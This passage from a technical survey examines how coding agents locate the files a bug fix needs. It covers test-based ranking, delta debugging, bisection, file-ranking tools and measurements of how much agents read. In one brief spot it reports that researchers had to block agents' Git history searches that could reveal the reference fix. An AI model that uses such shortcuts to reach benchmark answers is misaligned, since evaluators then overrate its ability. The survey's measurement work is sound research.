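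Parnin and Orso secretly changed the ranks for half of the other ten students. They moved the faulty Tetris statement from position 7 down to 35, and the faulty NanoXML statement from 83 up to 16. Neither change had a significant effect, though only a large effect would have been detectable in a group this small. Four students got around the worse Tetris rank by opening another statement near the top of the list that happened to be in the same function as the bug.

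In the logs of the main experiment, only one of the ten students who clicked on the faulty statement stopped using the list there. The other nine kept going for another ten minutes on average because they couldn't tell from the statement alone that it was wrong, which explains why rank mattered so little. A current model may recognize a faulty line more often than the students did, but the result is a reason not to limit an agent to the suspicious lines. It also fits the earlier evidence that a fix requires reading more code than it changes.

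### Stack traces, smaller inputs and version history

When a program crashes, it usually prints a stack trace, a list of the function calls in progress, each with its file and line number. In the NanoXML bug, the library stopped with an error message about a closing tag, `ns:Bar`, that didn't match the opening tag, `:Bar`. The trace lists eight calls in three files. To use it, a programmer or agent starts with the call that raised the error, skips calls to outside libraries, and works outwards through the callers.

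A trace takes little effort to get and is often precise, but it leaves out every function that has already returned. In NanoXML, the opening tag had lost its prefix before the error occurred, so the function that dropped the prefix may have already finished. In the calendar bug, the wrong time doesn't crash the program. By the time a test compares the result with the right answer, `parse_time` and `offset_for` have both returned, so the trace points only to the test file. It makes sense to read the files in a trace first, but not to exclude the rest.

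Delta debugging, which Andreas Zeller introduced in 1999, shrinks whatever triggers the failure. Suppose the calendar library fails on a file of 64 events, and nobody knows which event is to blame. The procedure is:

1. Split the input into two halves and run the program on each.
2. If one half still causes the failure, discard the other half and start again with the smaller input.
3. If neither does, split the input into smaller pieces and try removing one piece at a time.
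4. Stop when removing any single remaining piece makes the failure disappear.

If one event in Kathmandu causes the failure, six rounds of halving isolate it. The program runs less code on the smaller input, so the coverage record contains fewer files. The same procedure works on a list of code changes between a working version and a broken one, and can find two changes that cause the failure only in combination.

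Bisection searches the version history for the commit that introduced a fault. It needs a test that fails now and an old version on which the test passes. A tool such as Git's `bisect` command picks the commit halfway between that version and the current one and runs the test there. If the test passes, the fault came in later, and if the test fails, the fault came in at that commit or earlier. Each run halves the remaining range, so 1,000 commits take about ten runs. The fault is most likely in the files changed by the commit that bisection finds.

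Few other methods narrow the search this far, but bisection works only for regressions, meaning bugs in something that used to work. According to one issue for the plotting library Seaborn, one plot fails in version 0.11.1 but worked before 0.11, so bisection can use a version before 0.11 as its good version. If the calendar library has never handled Nepal correctly, there is no good version to find. The old versions must also still run, and the test result must change only once in the range. Even then, the commit that bisection finds may have exposed an older fault in a file it didn't touch.

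### Writing the missing test

Scoring, delta debugging and bisection all need a way to reproduce the failure, which a coding agent is rarely given. Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) note in *ReProAgent* that issue reports rarely include a runnable test, and the benchmarks hide their grading tests. The repository's existing tests normally all pass because none of them checks the faulty behaviour. With no failing tests, *F* is zero and neither formula gives a score.

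The agent therefore has to write a reproduction test, which fails because of the reported bug and will pass after a correct fix. Zhang and colleagues built an agent that writes such tests and evaluated it on SWT-Bench, which grades the test instead of the fix. Using GPT-5-mini, it wrote a valid test for 58% of the issues in the Lite subset and 70% in the Verified subset. Most work on reproduction tests concerns Python, but *Reproduction Test Generation for Java SWE Issues* (Ahmed and Shinnar, 2026) introduced the first comparable benchmark for Java, with 250 issues.

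Roughly a third of the issues yielded no valid test, which limits what test evidence can do for an agent. Writing a test can also require searching the repository first. Zhang and colleagues' agent starts by locating the bug, because it needs to know which functions to call and what they should return. In their example, a Django issue, an empty text field turns into a missing value when the program saves a message and loads it again. The agent had to find the code for saving and loading before it could write the test. A test written after such a search comes too late to limit it, but can still limit the reading that follows.

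A test may also fail for the wrong reason, such as a missing setting or a misspelled import. The usual safeguard is to run the test on the unfixed code and keep it only if it fails, but *Agentic Software Issue Resolution with Large Language Models* (2025) points out that this doesn't establish that the test fails for the reported reason. If it fails for another reason, its coverage record describes the wrong part of the program, and strictly limiting the agent to the files in that record could exclude the file with the bug.

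Agents already spend much of their effort on tests. *Rethinking the Value of Agent-Generated Tests for LLM-Based Software Engineering Agents* (2026) measured the span from an agent's first edit of a test file to its last, across six models. This span made up 38% of the steps on solved issues and 43% on unsolved ones. Recording code coverage during these test runs would add little work.

### What agents gain from running the code

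Some early agents applied the classic formulas directly. *Dissecting the SWE-Bench Leaderboards* (2025) describes CodeR, which generates reproduction tests, computes suspiciousness scores from them, and adds these to each file's text-search score. More recent systems give a language model the trace itself or a filtered version. Filtering is necessary because traces are enormous. *OrcaLoca* (2025) describes an agent that first collects suspicious names from the issue, including any stack trace in it. The agent then runs a snippet to reproduce the bug and uses the names to pick out the relevant parts of the resulting trace.

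*XAgent* (Huynh, Thongtanunam and colleagues, 2026) selects functions by comparing a failing run with a working one. The agent writes two nearly identical scripts, one that triggers the bug and one that works, then runs both and records every function call. It keeps the functions that appear only in the failing run, adds any mentioned in the issue, ranks the list by similarity to the issue text, and keeps the top 20. In one bug in the plotting library Matplotlib, clearing a figure while the user drags a slider freezes the program. The failing script ran 756 functions and the working one 758, but only 15 appeared in the failing run alone. Those 15 included `delaxes`, the function the developers fixed, even though it wasn't mentioned in the issue.

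This comparison fails when both runs call the same functions and differ only in the values. A script for Nepal and one for Paris would both call `parse_time`, `offset_for` and `to_minutes`, so the list of differences could be empty.

Huynh and colleagues tested XAgent with Claude Sonnet 4 on SWE-bench Lite, a set of 300 Python tasks whose fixes each change a single file. Compared with the reference patches, XAgent's choice of files to edit had a precision of 85% and a recall of 90%. SWE-agent, a widely used agent program without the trace comparison, had the same recall but a precision of 79% with the same model. XAgent therefore edited fewer wrong files but found no more of the right ones. Its list of 20 functions covered about 80% of cases, so restricting the agent to that list would have failed in about one case in five.

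*IssueExec* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) does not need a failing test. It uses passing tests as a guide to which code implements which feature. For example, an issue about serverless databases resembles the test name `test_create_serverless_db_cluster` much more than it resembles `_get_db_cluster_kwargs`, the function that needs fixing. The system picks the five existing tests closest to the issue, traces the code they run, and has a language model choose suspicious functions from the traces. It then searches the files containing those functions for related code and ranks the results.

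This can work only if existing tests run the code that needs fixing. Liu and colleagues checked 929 issues from 18 Python repositories. The full test suites ran 97% of the files that developers later changed, but only 67% of the functions. They ran 58% of all functions in the repositories, so they were only slightly more likely to run a function that needed fixing than any other function. Existing test coverage is therefore a reasonable way to filter files but a poor way to filter functions.

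On SWE-bench Lite, with the 2024 model GPT-4o, IssueExec ranked the right file first for 70% of issues, compared with 59% for the best competing system, Agentless, which narrows the repository in fixed steps without tracing. When each system could list three files, both included the right one for 78% of issues. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet, IssueExec still led with three files, at 77% against 72% for the next best system. Traces seem to help more with ranking the right file first than with getting it onto the list at all, so they would help less when the limit allows several files.

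The traces also excluded needed code fairly often. In a separate check on 340 issues, Liu and colleagues picked five tests by simple text similarity, and for 24% of the issues those tests missed at least one function that needed changing. In one Django task, even the full system chose tests that ran other methods of the right class but not the faulty one. In a task from the documentation tool Sphinx, the tests ran the faulty code, but it was so many calls deep that the system cut it from the trace to save space.

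Newer tools let an agent request run-time information when it needs it. *Dynamic analysis enhances issue resolution* (2026) presents a tracer that the agent can call like any other tool, and *Empowering Autonomous Debugging Agents with Efficient Dynamic Analysis* (2026) does the same with a debugger. Both tools can show variable values, which would reveal the wrong offset in the calendar bug even when the calls look normal.

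*SemLoc* (2026) takes this further by having a language model state what should be true at certain points in the code, such as that the time-zone offset for Nepal equals 345 minutes, and turning each statement into an automatic check. On 809 real bugs, broken checks distinguished failing tests from passing ones where coverage could not. The system's first guess was still not statistically significantly more accurate than a language model's guess from the same inputs. But the tests confirmed two thirds of the system's first guesses, and 93.6% of those confirmed were correct. An agent could use this confirmation to decide when a short reading list is probably safe and when to keep searching.

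## Ranking tests: how well search tools find the files a fix changed

Few issues come with a failing test, but nearly all describe the problem in words. A localizer can use that description to rank files before anyone runs the program. Researchers often test such tools without asking an agent to write a patch. They give the tool the issue and the repository as it was before the fix, and it returns a list of files with the most likely first. They then compare the list with a reference set, usually the files in the reference patch. This tests the search separately from the editing, so it doesn't show whether an agent would have fixed the bug with that list.

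Papers score the lists in different ways. The fix for the calendar issue changes `parse.py`, `zones.py` and `docs/timezones.md`. Suppose a tool returns `zones.py`, `format.py`, `parse.py`, `units.py` and `cli.py`, in that order:

- Under the most lenient measure, the tool succeeds if its first *k* files include at least one changed file. This tool succeeds even at *k* = 1.
- A stricter measure requires all the changed files to be among the first *k*. This tool fails even at *k* = 5, because the documentation page is missing.
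- The F1 score combines precision *P* and recall *R* as 2*PR*/(*P* + *R*). Here precision is 2/5 and recall is 2/3, so F1 is 0.5.

When a fix changes only one file, the first two measures give the same result. Every fix in SWE-bench Lite changes only one file, and many of the published scores come from that benchmark.

### Matching words and meanings

The standard baseline is BM25, a formula from the 1990s that search engines still use. It gives a file points for each word it shares with the issue, and more points for rare words. With the usual settings, a common version is:

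```
score(file) = sum, over each word in the issue, of
              idf × 2.2 × n / (n + 1.2 × (0.25 + 0.75 × L))

idf = ln(1 + (N − d + 0.5) / (d + 0.5))
```

Here *n* is how often the word occurs in the file, *L* is the file's length divided by the average length, *N* is the number of files in the repository, and *d* is the number of files that contain the word.

Suppose "offset" occurs in 5 of the calendar library's 400 files (idf 4.29) and "time" in 200 (idf 0.69). If `zones.py` is of average length and contains "offset" three times and "time" ten times, these two words add 6.74 + 1.36 = 8.10 points to its score. A file of the same length that contains "time" 50 times but never "offset" gets only 1.49 points, because each repetition of a word adds less than the one before.

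BugLocator, which Zhou, Zhang and Lo introduced in 2012, also compares words. It favours longer files, which tend to contain more bugs, and files that developers changed for similar past bug reports.

Word matching fails when the issue and the code use different words. A user may write that "clocks in Kathmandu are wrong", while the code contains only terms like "offset" and "zone". Embedding search is meant to solve this by using a neural network trained to turn texts with related meanings into similar lists of numbers. The tool compares the issue's list with the list for each piece of code, and usually gives each file the score of its best-matching piece.

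How much these methods find depends heavily on how many files they may return. *SWE-Tester* (2026) reports these results for BM25 on SWT-Bench Verified:

| Files returned | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 39.6% | 43.6% |
| 4 | 16.9% | 59.7% |
| 30 | 3.4% | 87.7% |

The paper dismisses the 30-file list as too noisy to give to a model. The list looks better as a limit on which files an agent may open. In a repository of 1,500 files, it would exclude 98% of the files without using a language model, but it would also exclude about one in eight of the files that the fix changes.

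### Agentless, LocAgent and CoSIL

A language model can judge whether a file is relevant, but it can't read a whole large repository at once. Three well-known localizers handle this differently.

Agentless narrows the search in fixed steps. It first gives the model the issue and the tree of folders and file names, and prompts it to pick suspicious files. It then shows the model the classes and functions in those files so it can pick the relevant ones, and finally prompts it for the lines to edit. The model can't decide to search elsewhere.

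*LocAgent* (Chen, Tang and colleagues, 2025) lets the model navigate a graph of the code. The nodes are folders, files, classes and functions, and the edges record which node contains, imports, calls or inherits from which. One tool finds nodes by keyword, another returns everything within a chosen number of hops of a node, and a third fetches the full code. For the calendar issue, the model might search for "offset", find `offset_for`, and follow the call edges backwards to `parse_time` and `format_time`.

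*CoSIL* (Jiang, Ren and colleagues, 2025) starts like Agentless, with the model choosing files from the folder tree. The tool then builds a graph of the chosen files' direct imports from their import statements and shows it to the model, which can add, drop or reorder files. If the model first picked only `parse.py`, the graph would show that this file imports `zones.py`. CoSIL then searches function by function within the chosen files, and uses a second prompt to have the model reject any function that looks irrelevant before the search follows its calls.

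These are the reported file-level results on SWE-bench Lite. All of the language models are from 2024.

| Method | Language model | Right file first | Right file in first five | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | none | 39% | 62% | Chen, Tang and colleagues |
| CodeRankEmbed (embedding search) | none | 53% | 85% | Chen, Tang and colleagues |
| Agentless | GPT-4o | 67% | 74% | Chen, Tang and colleagues |
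| Agentless | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 73% | 80% | Chen, Tang and colleagues |
| LocAgent | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 78% | 94% | Chen, Tang and colleagues |
| Agentless | Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 58% | 73% | Jiang and colleagues |
| CoSIL | Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 61% | 83% | Jiang and colleagues |
| CoSIL | GPT-4o | 65% | 88% | Jiang and colleagues |

The two papers use slightly different sets of tasks, 274 and 300, so small differences between their scores mean little. The last score column understates Agentless, which often returned fewer than five files. When Jiang and colleagues scored the output released by Agentless's makers, the right file was in the first five for 85% of tasks.

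CoSIL's advantage over Agentless is therefore small for files but much larger for functions. With Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, CoSIL ranked a correct function first for 43% of tasks, compared with 25% for Agentless. A limit on which files an agent reads wouldn't benefit much from better function ranking.

Both teams also removed parts of their systems to see what each part contributed. Using a small model they had trained for the job, Chen, Tang and colleagues found that LocAgent ranked the right file in its top five for 88.3% of tasks. Limiting the graph walk to one hop lowered this to 86.9%, and removing the walk altogether lowered it to 86.1%. Removing keyword search lowered it to 69.0%, so keyword search contributed much more than the graph walk to choosing files. The walk mattered more for finding functions than for finding files, and removing it lowered function accuracy by more than five points.

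The import graph helped CoSIL more. Without it, the share of tasks where CoSIL ranked the right file first fell from 61% to 54%. The graph probably helps because CoSIL's model sees only file names at this stage, so the imports are its only other information about what the files do. An agent that can open the files would see the same import statements there.

### What exploring the repository adds

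All of these scores come from single-file fixes. The Ansible study by Fattha and colleagues covers harder cases. Its November 2026 version expands the original set of 19 issues to 105. These come from Ansible, the library catalogue Open Library and the web browser qutebrowser. The fixes change 324 source and documentation files, about three per issue, and 83 of the 105 fixes change more than one file.

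Most methods used the same small model, Claude Haiku 4.5. In one condition, the model received only the issue and had to name files from its prior knowledge of the project. In others, it explored the repository over many turns, either writing its own Python search commands or using ready-made search and reading tools. The most elaborate version divided the repository into areas and assigned a specialist agent to each.

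| Method | Model | F1 | Issues with every file found (of 105) | Tokens per issue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model without the repository | Haiku 4.5 | 0.20 | 13 | 1,000 |
| Model without the repository | Sonnet 4.6 | 0.36 | 18 | 1,000 |
| CoSIL | Haiku 4.5 | 0.38 | 32 | 4,000 |
| Agentless | Haiku 4.5 | 0.40 | 28 | 4,000 |
| LocAgent | Haiku 4.5 | 0.54 | 50 | 1.37 million |
| Agent writing its own search commands | Haiku 4.5 | 0.60 | 46 | 320,000 |
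| Agent with search and reading tools | Haiku 4.5 | 0.70 | 51 | 850,000 |
| Specialist agents for each area | Haiku 4.5 | 0.66 | 50 | 1.12 million |
| Codex | GPT-6.1-Terra | 0.75 | 50 | 110,000 |

Exploring made by far the largest difference, raising the small model's F1 from 0.20 to 0.60. A better agent program raised it to about 0.70. The specialist agents brought no improvement, and neither did starting the agents with the files Agentless had chosen.

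BM25, a simple word search, beat both Agentless and CoSIL on Open Library and qutebrowser, with F1 scores of 0.50 and 0.45. On the three sets of Ansible issues, its F1 was 0.31 to 0.43. BugLocator's ranking formula, without its use of past bug reports, scored slightly below BM25 on every set. Agentless and CoSIL might do better with the larger models they were designed for, but BM25 is a serious alternative to either on an unfamiliar repository.

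F1 is also a questionable guide for setting a reading limit, because it penalizes unnecessary files as heavily as missing ones. LocAgent returned longer lists than Codex and had a much lower F1, but both found every changed file for about 50 issues. On Python files alone, LocAgent's lists contained 81% of the changed files at 45% precision, which is a reasonable tradeoff when the agent can skip files it doesn't need. Similarly, adding Agentless's choices to those of the specialist agents raised recall to 0.73 but lowered precision to 0.39.

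In the study's first version, giving Haiku access to the files appeared to lower its F1 on the 19 Ansible issues from 0.20 to 0.15. The new version finds a large gain on the same issues. The earlier result probably came from experiment software that let the model answer before it had seen the output of its commands, a problem the new version warns about.

The new version also did more to prevent cheating. A normal copy of a repository contains its later history, including the fix, so Fattha and colleagues gave the agents a copy with only the code from before the fix. Their software still had to block 69 Git commands, including searches of the whole history for words from the issue. Studies without these precautions may overstate how well agents search.

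### Tests, documentation and new files

For the 19 original issues, the benchmark's reference patches include only 63 of the 171 files that the developers changed, and 89 of the 108 missing files are tests. As a result, agents that explored the test folders and listed many tests scored badly in the study's first version.

The new version avoids most of this. It applies one rule to all three repositories, counting source and documentation files (66 for the 19 issues) and removing tests and changelogs from the predictions before scoring. The specialist agents would have scored lower if those files had been left in. The order of the methods stayed the same when the researchers scored the unfiltered lists against all the existing files that the developers changed, including tests. Listing too many tests does less harm when the list is used to limit what an agent reads than it does in these scores,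 since an agent often needs to read tests anyway. The main harm is that the agent uses more tokens.

Documentation is a more serious gap. In the Ansible issues from 2020, the best agents found 29% of the documentation files that needed changes, and Codex found 23%. Agentless, CoSIL and LocAgent found none, because they index only Python files. On qutebrowser, Codex found 91%, but nine of the 11 documentation changes were to one settings page, which a script generates from a settings file and which always changes with that file. The Ansible changes were to guides spread over 15 files, and the issues didn't mention them. So agents can find documentation when the code points to it, but they mostly miss guides written by hand. Co-change could suggest some of these guides, but the study didn't try it.

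Most localization benchmarks score only code, so they don't measure how well tools find the other files a fix changed. *A Benchmark for Localizing Code and Non-Code Issues in Software Projects* (2025) also counts tests, configuration files and documentation across 1,100 issues, and finds that existing methods do worse on this benchmark than on SWE-bench Lite.

No method was good at predicting which files a fix would create. The fixes created ten source files and 175 other files, including tests and changelog entries. The best methods named 30% of the new source files and 2% of the rest. These misses matter when limiting which files an agent can edit, but not which it can read, since it can't read a file that doesn't exist yet. A tool that enforces a list of allowed files should let the agent create new ones.

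### Searching from a failure or an edit

An agent often has more information than the issue provides. It may have seen a test fail, or it may have changed one file and need to know what else the change affects. *Agent Retrieval Bench* (Qin and Xie, 2026) builds search tasks from these situations, using 25 repositories in six languages.

For 101 tasks, the query is the output of a failing test. In one, from the Go web framework Gin, the compiler reports that `debug_test.go` uses an undefined name, `runtimeVersion`. The fix belongs in `debug.go`, which doesn't appear in the output. For another 58 tasks, the query is an edit, and the tool must find the other files it affects. One comes from clap, a Rust library for reading command-line options. The edit lets the parser handle several default values instead of one. The tool must find `arg.rs`, where programmers declare options, and a test file.

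The next table gives the average share of needed files among the first 20. RepoMap ranks files by their names, the symbols they define and the references between them. The two Qwen3 models are embedding models of different sizes.

| Method | From failure output | From an edit |
|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 49% | 50% |
| RepoMap | 84% | 62% |
| Qwen3-Embedding-4B | 51% | 71% |
| Qwen3-Embedding-8B | 80% | 68% |

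Embedding search did worse on failures partly because it ranks files that resemble the error text higher, which are often the tests. RepoMap can follow references from the test to the code. Merging the rankings of RepoMap and the larger embedding model raised the share for failures to 88%.

RepoMap's lead may not carry over to other projects. Gin supplied 56 of the 101 failure tasks, and the Python library Click supplied another 26. When Qin and Xie weighted every repository equally across all the tasks with a known answer, RepoMap's share fell from 63% to 46%, while the smaller embedding model's share stayed at 63%. The failing tests also came from the developers' fixes, so an agent that has to write its own test may get less helpful output.

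A file list that a tool makes once, at the start, can miss files that a later edit affects, because which files are affected depends on the edit and the issue may give no hint of them. In the edit tasks, even when the tools could see the edit, the best five-file lists contained only 49% of the needed files.

Coding agents that searched for themselves also missed needed files. On 287 tasks (the failures, plus tasks about finding related tests and following up review comments), GPT-5.4-mini opened none of the needed files in 35% of cases. GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, running in Codex, opened none in 27% and 29%. In 17% of the tasks, the larger embedding model listed a needed file that GPT-5.4 never opened, and in 10%, GPT-5.4 opened a needed file that the embedding model didn't list.

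A small pilot tested whether giving an agent a list of files at the start helps it find the ones it needs. GPT-5.5 ran once on each of 45 tasks, with different starting files. It reached a needed file in 51% of tasks with no list and in 80% with files from a simple word search. Random irrelevant files also raised the share, to 73%, apparently because they led the agent to search longer. Much of the benefit may therefore come from longer searches rather than the quality of the list.

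A localizer would be more useful if it could flag its own unreliable lists. Qin and Xie included 50 real issues that had no fix in the repository because the cause was a user's mistake or a fault in other software. They tried discarding any list whose top score fell below a threshold. For all three search tools they tested, this removed so many good lists that overall success fell. With word search, it fell from 50% to 29%. A low search score is therefore a poor signal for when to lift a reading limit.

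### File names and memory

A model can name the right file without understanding any code. The file name may match words in the issue, or the training data may have included the project or even the fix. In a private repository, file names still help, but the model was not trained on the code.

In *What File-Level Hits Hide in Bug Localization*, Chen, Lao and colleagues (2026) measured how much localizers depend on file paths. They trained two versions of a Qwen2.5 model to rank files, one on paths alone and the other on paths plus the first 50 lines of code. On SWE-bench Lite, adding the code made almost no difference, with the versions ranking the right file first 56% and 57% of the time. When the researchers replaced the paths with meaningless identifiers, the version with code fell to 40% and the version without it fell to 0.3%.

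Another test swapped the correct file's path with a random file's path and left the code in place. The model that could see code then ranked the random file first in 63% of the cases it had previously got right.

Tools that can open whole files vary more in how much they depend on file names. On 193 issues with meaningless paths, Agentless's performance collapsed, because it chooses files by name before reading any. GPT-4.1-mini also did much worse, but GPT-6.1-Sol did about as well as with the real paths. A strong agent can apparently do without informative names. Real repositories rarely have paths that unhelpful. When Chen, Lao and colleagues replaced each file's name with the oldest one in its version history, accuracy fell by only 3.5 points.

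A descriptive file name is fair evidence of which file to change, so none of this shows memorization. But *The SWE-Bench Illusion*, by Liang and colleagues (2025), argued that strong models' performance on SWE-bench comes partly from memorization rather than reasoning. OpenAI later found that Claude Opus 4.5 could reproduce an exact file path, which supports this for at least some tasks.

In the Ansible study, models without repository access seemed to rely on a vague memory of popular projects. Haiku's F1 was 0.26 to 0.32 on Ansible but only 0.10 on the two less widely used projects. It often got the folders wrong, and 36% of the paths it listed were source files that didn't exist. That share was 1% for the agent with search and reading tools, so reading the repository seems to correct such errors. Fattha and colleagues caution that they can't tell familiarity with a project apart from memory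 of particular fixes using their data.

Others think the effect on scores is small. *Can Old Tests Do New Tricks for Resolving SWE Issues?* (2025) cites earlier benchmark papers that argued this, including the original SWE-bench paper, which found no link between a task's date and its difficulty. But that finding applies to models from 2023. In *Reformulate, Retrieve, Localize* (2025), Caumartin and Melo treat their own localizer's gains as an upper bound on real performance, because the models may have seen the projects before. This seems the safer way to read any SWE-bench score, particularly for a tool that chooses files by name.

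### Why a good average can be a poor limit

Suppose a localizer finds each needed file with a probability of 0.9, and that missing one file doesn't make it more likely to miss another. The chance of finding all of them is then 0.9 multiplied by itself once for each file:

| Files needed | Chance that the list contains all of them |
|---|---|
| 1 | 90% |
| 2 | 81% |
| 4 | 66% |
| 8 | 43% |

The reference patches in SWE-bench Pro change about four files on average. A hard limit built on this localizer would exclude at least one needed file in about a third of four-file tasks. To reduce that to one task in ten, the localizer would have to find each file with probability 0.974.

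In practice, misses aren't independent. Suppose ten tasks have four files each and the localizer finds 36 of the 40, for an average recall of 90%. If all four missing files belong to one task, nine of the ten lists are complete, so the full-coverage rate is also 90%. If they belong to four different tasks, the rate falls to 60%.

On the 19 Ansible issues from 2020, scored against the benchmark's 63 files, the agent with search and reading tools found 64% of the files but had a complete list for only 35% of the issues. No method had a complete list for more than 49% of all 105 Ansible issues, or for more than 38% of the 83 with several files.

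These rates are for lists of files to edit, so they only approximate how often a reading limit would fail. Some of the missing files were documentation that an agent could leave unchanged and still pass the tests, and an agent choosing files to read would probably list more files. But an agent may also need to read files that the fix didn't change. A miss rate above 50% is still far too high for a hard limit on multi-file fixes. On SWE-bench Lite, where each fix changes one file, LocAgent's five-file lists missed that file only 6% of the time. A short list is much safer when the fix is known to be in one file, but that is rarely clear from the issue text.

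## Observed runs: how agents search and how much they read

If a localizer doesn't give an agent a list of files before it starts, the agent chooses what to read as it works, and its trajectory shows every file it opened. Several research groups have compared these trajectories with the developers' fixes to measure how much agents read when nothing limits them, and how much of that reading the fix required.

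### How agents find files

*Understanding Code Agent Behaviour* (Majgaonkar, Fei and colleagues, 2025) divides a run into five phases: finding relevant files, reproducing the bug, forming a hypothesis, making the first significant edit, and testing it. If the test fails, the agent returns to the first phase, so it may search for files at any point in a run. The paper also examines issues that only one of three agents from 2024 and 2025 had solved. In one, the code checker Pylint ignored the user's list of files to skip. OpenHands identified a method that collects files before the skip rules apply as the likely cause, changed it, and solved the issue. Another agent, Prometheus, identified the same likely cause but kept reading to find out how Pylint handles its settings, and reached a limit on its run before writing a patch.

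Kim and colleagues counted each kind of action in a much larger set of runs. With the agent program SWE-Agent, GPT-5 made about 31 tool calls per task on SWE-bench Verified. About nine opened a file, five were shell commands for finding code, and four edited or created a file. Most of the rest were other shell commands.

Agents often open only part of a file. *CONTEXTBENCH* measured this for four models of 2025, all using a simple agent program that works through shell commands:

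| Model | Reading steps per task | Lines per step | Overlap with earlier reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 5.9 | 119 | 49% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 14.4 | 30 | 71% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 7.6 | 26 | 56% |
| Devstral 2 | 22.2 | 12 | 67% |

Multiplying the first two columns gives roughly 200 to 700 lines per task, a tiny part of a repository with hundreds of thousands of lines. The last column shows that 49% to 71% of what an average step retrieved overlapped with what the agent had already inspected. Limiting which files an agent may open wouldn't prevent this repetition, because the agent could still reread the allowed files.

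Text search is quick, but it can narrow an agent's attention too early. *CONTEXTBENCH* describes an OpenHands run on an issue in which Django ignored a database's time-zone setting. The agent searched for a function name that occurs only in the MySQL code, then concentrated on MySQL. It had seen the SQLite and Oracle folders in a directory listing but didn't follow up on them, although they needed attention too. Because it couldn't run MySQL, it reproduced the bug in SQLite, yet it fixed only MySQL. A dependency graph would probably have helped, because the code for all three databases builds on the same base class.

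### How many files they open

Kim and colleagues analyzed 16,758 agent runs with a method called TRAJEVAL. The runs come from GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and five Qwen3 models of 8 to 480 billion parameters, on SWE-bench Verified and PolyBench Verified. Each model worked in up to three agent programs. SWE-Agent has special commands for viewing and editing files, OpenHands has a shell and tools for reading and writing files, and LiveSWEAgent has only a shell.

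TRAJEVAL compares each run with the reference patch in three stages:

- **Search** compares the files that the agent opened with the files that the patch changes.
- **Read** compares the functions that appeared in the agent's tool output with the functions that the patch changes.
- **Edit** compares the functions that the agent changed with the functions that the patch changes.

Each stage has its own precision and recall. These are the averages on SWE-bench Verified:

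| Measure | SWE-Agent | OpenHands | LiveSWEAgent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Files opened per task | 8.2 | 9.5 | 7.8 |
| Search precision | 0.12 | 0.08 | 0.10 |
| Search recall | 0.78 | 0.74 | 0.72 |
| Read precision | 0.05 | 0.06 | 0.04 |
| Read recall | 0.65 | 0.71 | 0.58 |
| Edit precision | 0.25 | 0.18 | 0.15 |
| Edit recall | 0.68 | 0.52 | 0.45 |

These averages are imprecise. For SWE-Agent, a file named in a search command counts as opened, even if the agent saw only one matching line. It is also unclear which models the averages cover, because the same summary's tool-call figures for the three programs (30.7, 24.2 and 13.5 per task) are for GPT-5 alone.

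Still, an agent that opens eight to ten files in an average SWE-bench repository opens less than 1% of the files there. A generous limit, such as the 30-file word-search list from the previous section, would allow about three times as many files as agents open without one. It could still protect sensitive files, but it would save few tokens unless it also changed which files the agent chose.

### Six times too many, or twelve?

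Kim and colleagues conclude that agents inspect 8 to 12 times more files and 17 to 25 times more functions than necessary. These figures roughly match the inverse of precision, which is 0.08 to 0.12 for files and 0.04 to 0.06 for functions.

Dividing the average number of files opened by the average number changed gives a smaller ratio. The reported average is 1.4 changed files per reference patch. SWE-Agent opens 8.2 files on average, 5.9 times as many, and the ratios for OpenHands and LiveSWEAgent are 6.8 and 5.6. With the more likely average of 1.2 changed files, all three ratios are between six and eight.

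The two methods differ mainly in how they treat files that the agent failed to find. Suppose two runs each need to change one file. The first run opens four files, including the right one, so its precision is 0.25. The second opens six files and misses the right one, so its precision is 0. Average precision is 0.125, and its inverse is 8. The ratio of files opened to files that needed changing is ten to two, or 5. Inverse precision is higher because the second run opened six files and none of them was correct.

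The same thing happens in the real data. OpenHands opened 9.5 files with a precision of 0.08, which suggests it found only about 0.8 changed files per task, out of 1.2 or 1.4. Some of the apparent over-reading is therefore a failure to find the right file. The ratio of averages is the better guide to how many files a reading list should hold, and it suggests that agents open about six or seven files for each one they need to change.

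### Were the other files unnecessary?

A file that the patch leaves unchanged may still have been worth reading. The one-hop neighbourhood described in the first section holds about 12 files. Agents open nearly that many, but their average recall against the neighbourhood is only 0.292, or three or four of its files. If an agent opens eight or nine files in total, about five are neither changed by the patch nor directly connected to the changed functions.

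This is a rough estimate, because the recall figure covers both benchmarks and the counts of opened files cover only one. Kim and colleagues don't classify the remaining files, which could be tests, documentation, more distant code, or files that happened to match a search term. But a hard limit of one hop would probably block more than half of the files agents currently read, so it would change their behaviour considerably.

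Kim and colleagues also tried using every function in each changed file as the reference set. A changed file contains 102 functions on average, and agents that find the right file usually see only a small part of it, so 94.5% of trajectories would count as having read too little by this standard.

There is some evidence that different correct fixes for a task need much of the same code, which supports judging an agent's reading by the developers' patch. Models that solved the same task changed exactly the same functions 93.7% of the time and at least one of the same files 99.4% of the time. For 82 tasks, *CONTEXTBENCH* took alternative patches that passed the tests and traced the code each one needed. On average, 95% of the code needed by either of two patches was needed by both.

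The alternative patches in that comparison were semantically equivalent, so they probably agree more than correct fixes generally do. Kim and colleagues found less similar fixes in 106 successful runs, 8.6% of the total, where the agent changed fewer than 80% of the functions in the reference patch. In one Django task, the agent fixed the bug in `contenttypes/fields.py`, while the developers changed `fields/__init__.py`.

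These comparisons support using the reference patch to judge where an agent edits. They are much weaker evidence of what it needed to read, because a finished fix doesn't show which explanations the agent had to rule out first. In the calendar bug, an agent might open `format.py` to check whether the program calculates the right time but displays it wrongly. If the formatting code is correct, no correct fix will change that file, but the agent learns from reading it to look elsewhere. "Not changed by the fix" therefore describes these files more accurately than "unnecessary". Researchers have to hide the files and see whether the agent still succeeds to find out how many it could do without.

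### Why ContextBench finds much higher precision

*CONTEXTBENCH* reports file precision of 0.34 to 0.71 for five agent programs, compared with 0.08 to 0.12 in TRAJEVAL. All five used GPT-5 on a subset of 500 tasks:

| Agent program | File recall | File precision | Resolve rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| mini-SWE-agent | 0.68 | 0.71 | 47.2% |
| SWE-agent | 0.73 | 0.54 | 49.0% |
| OpenHands | 0.73 | 0.40 | 49.0% |
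| Agentless | 0.61 | 0.35 | 45.2% |
| Prometheus | 0.72 | 0.34 | 51.2% |

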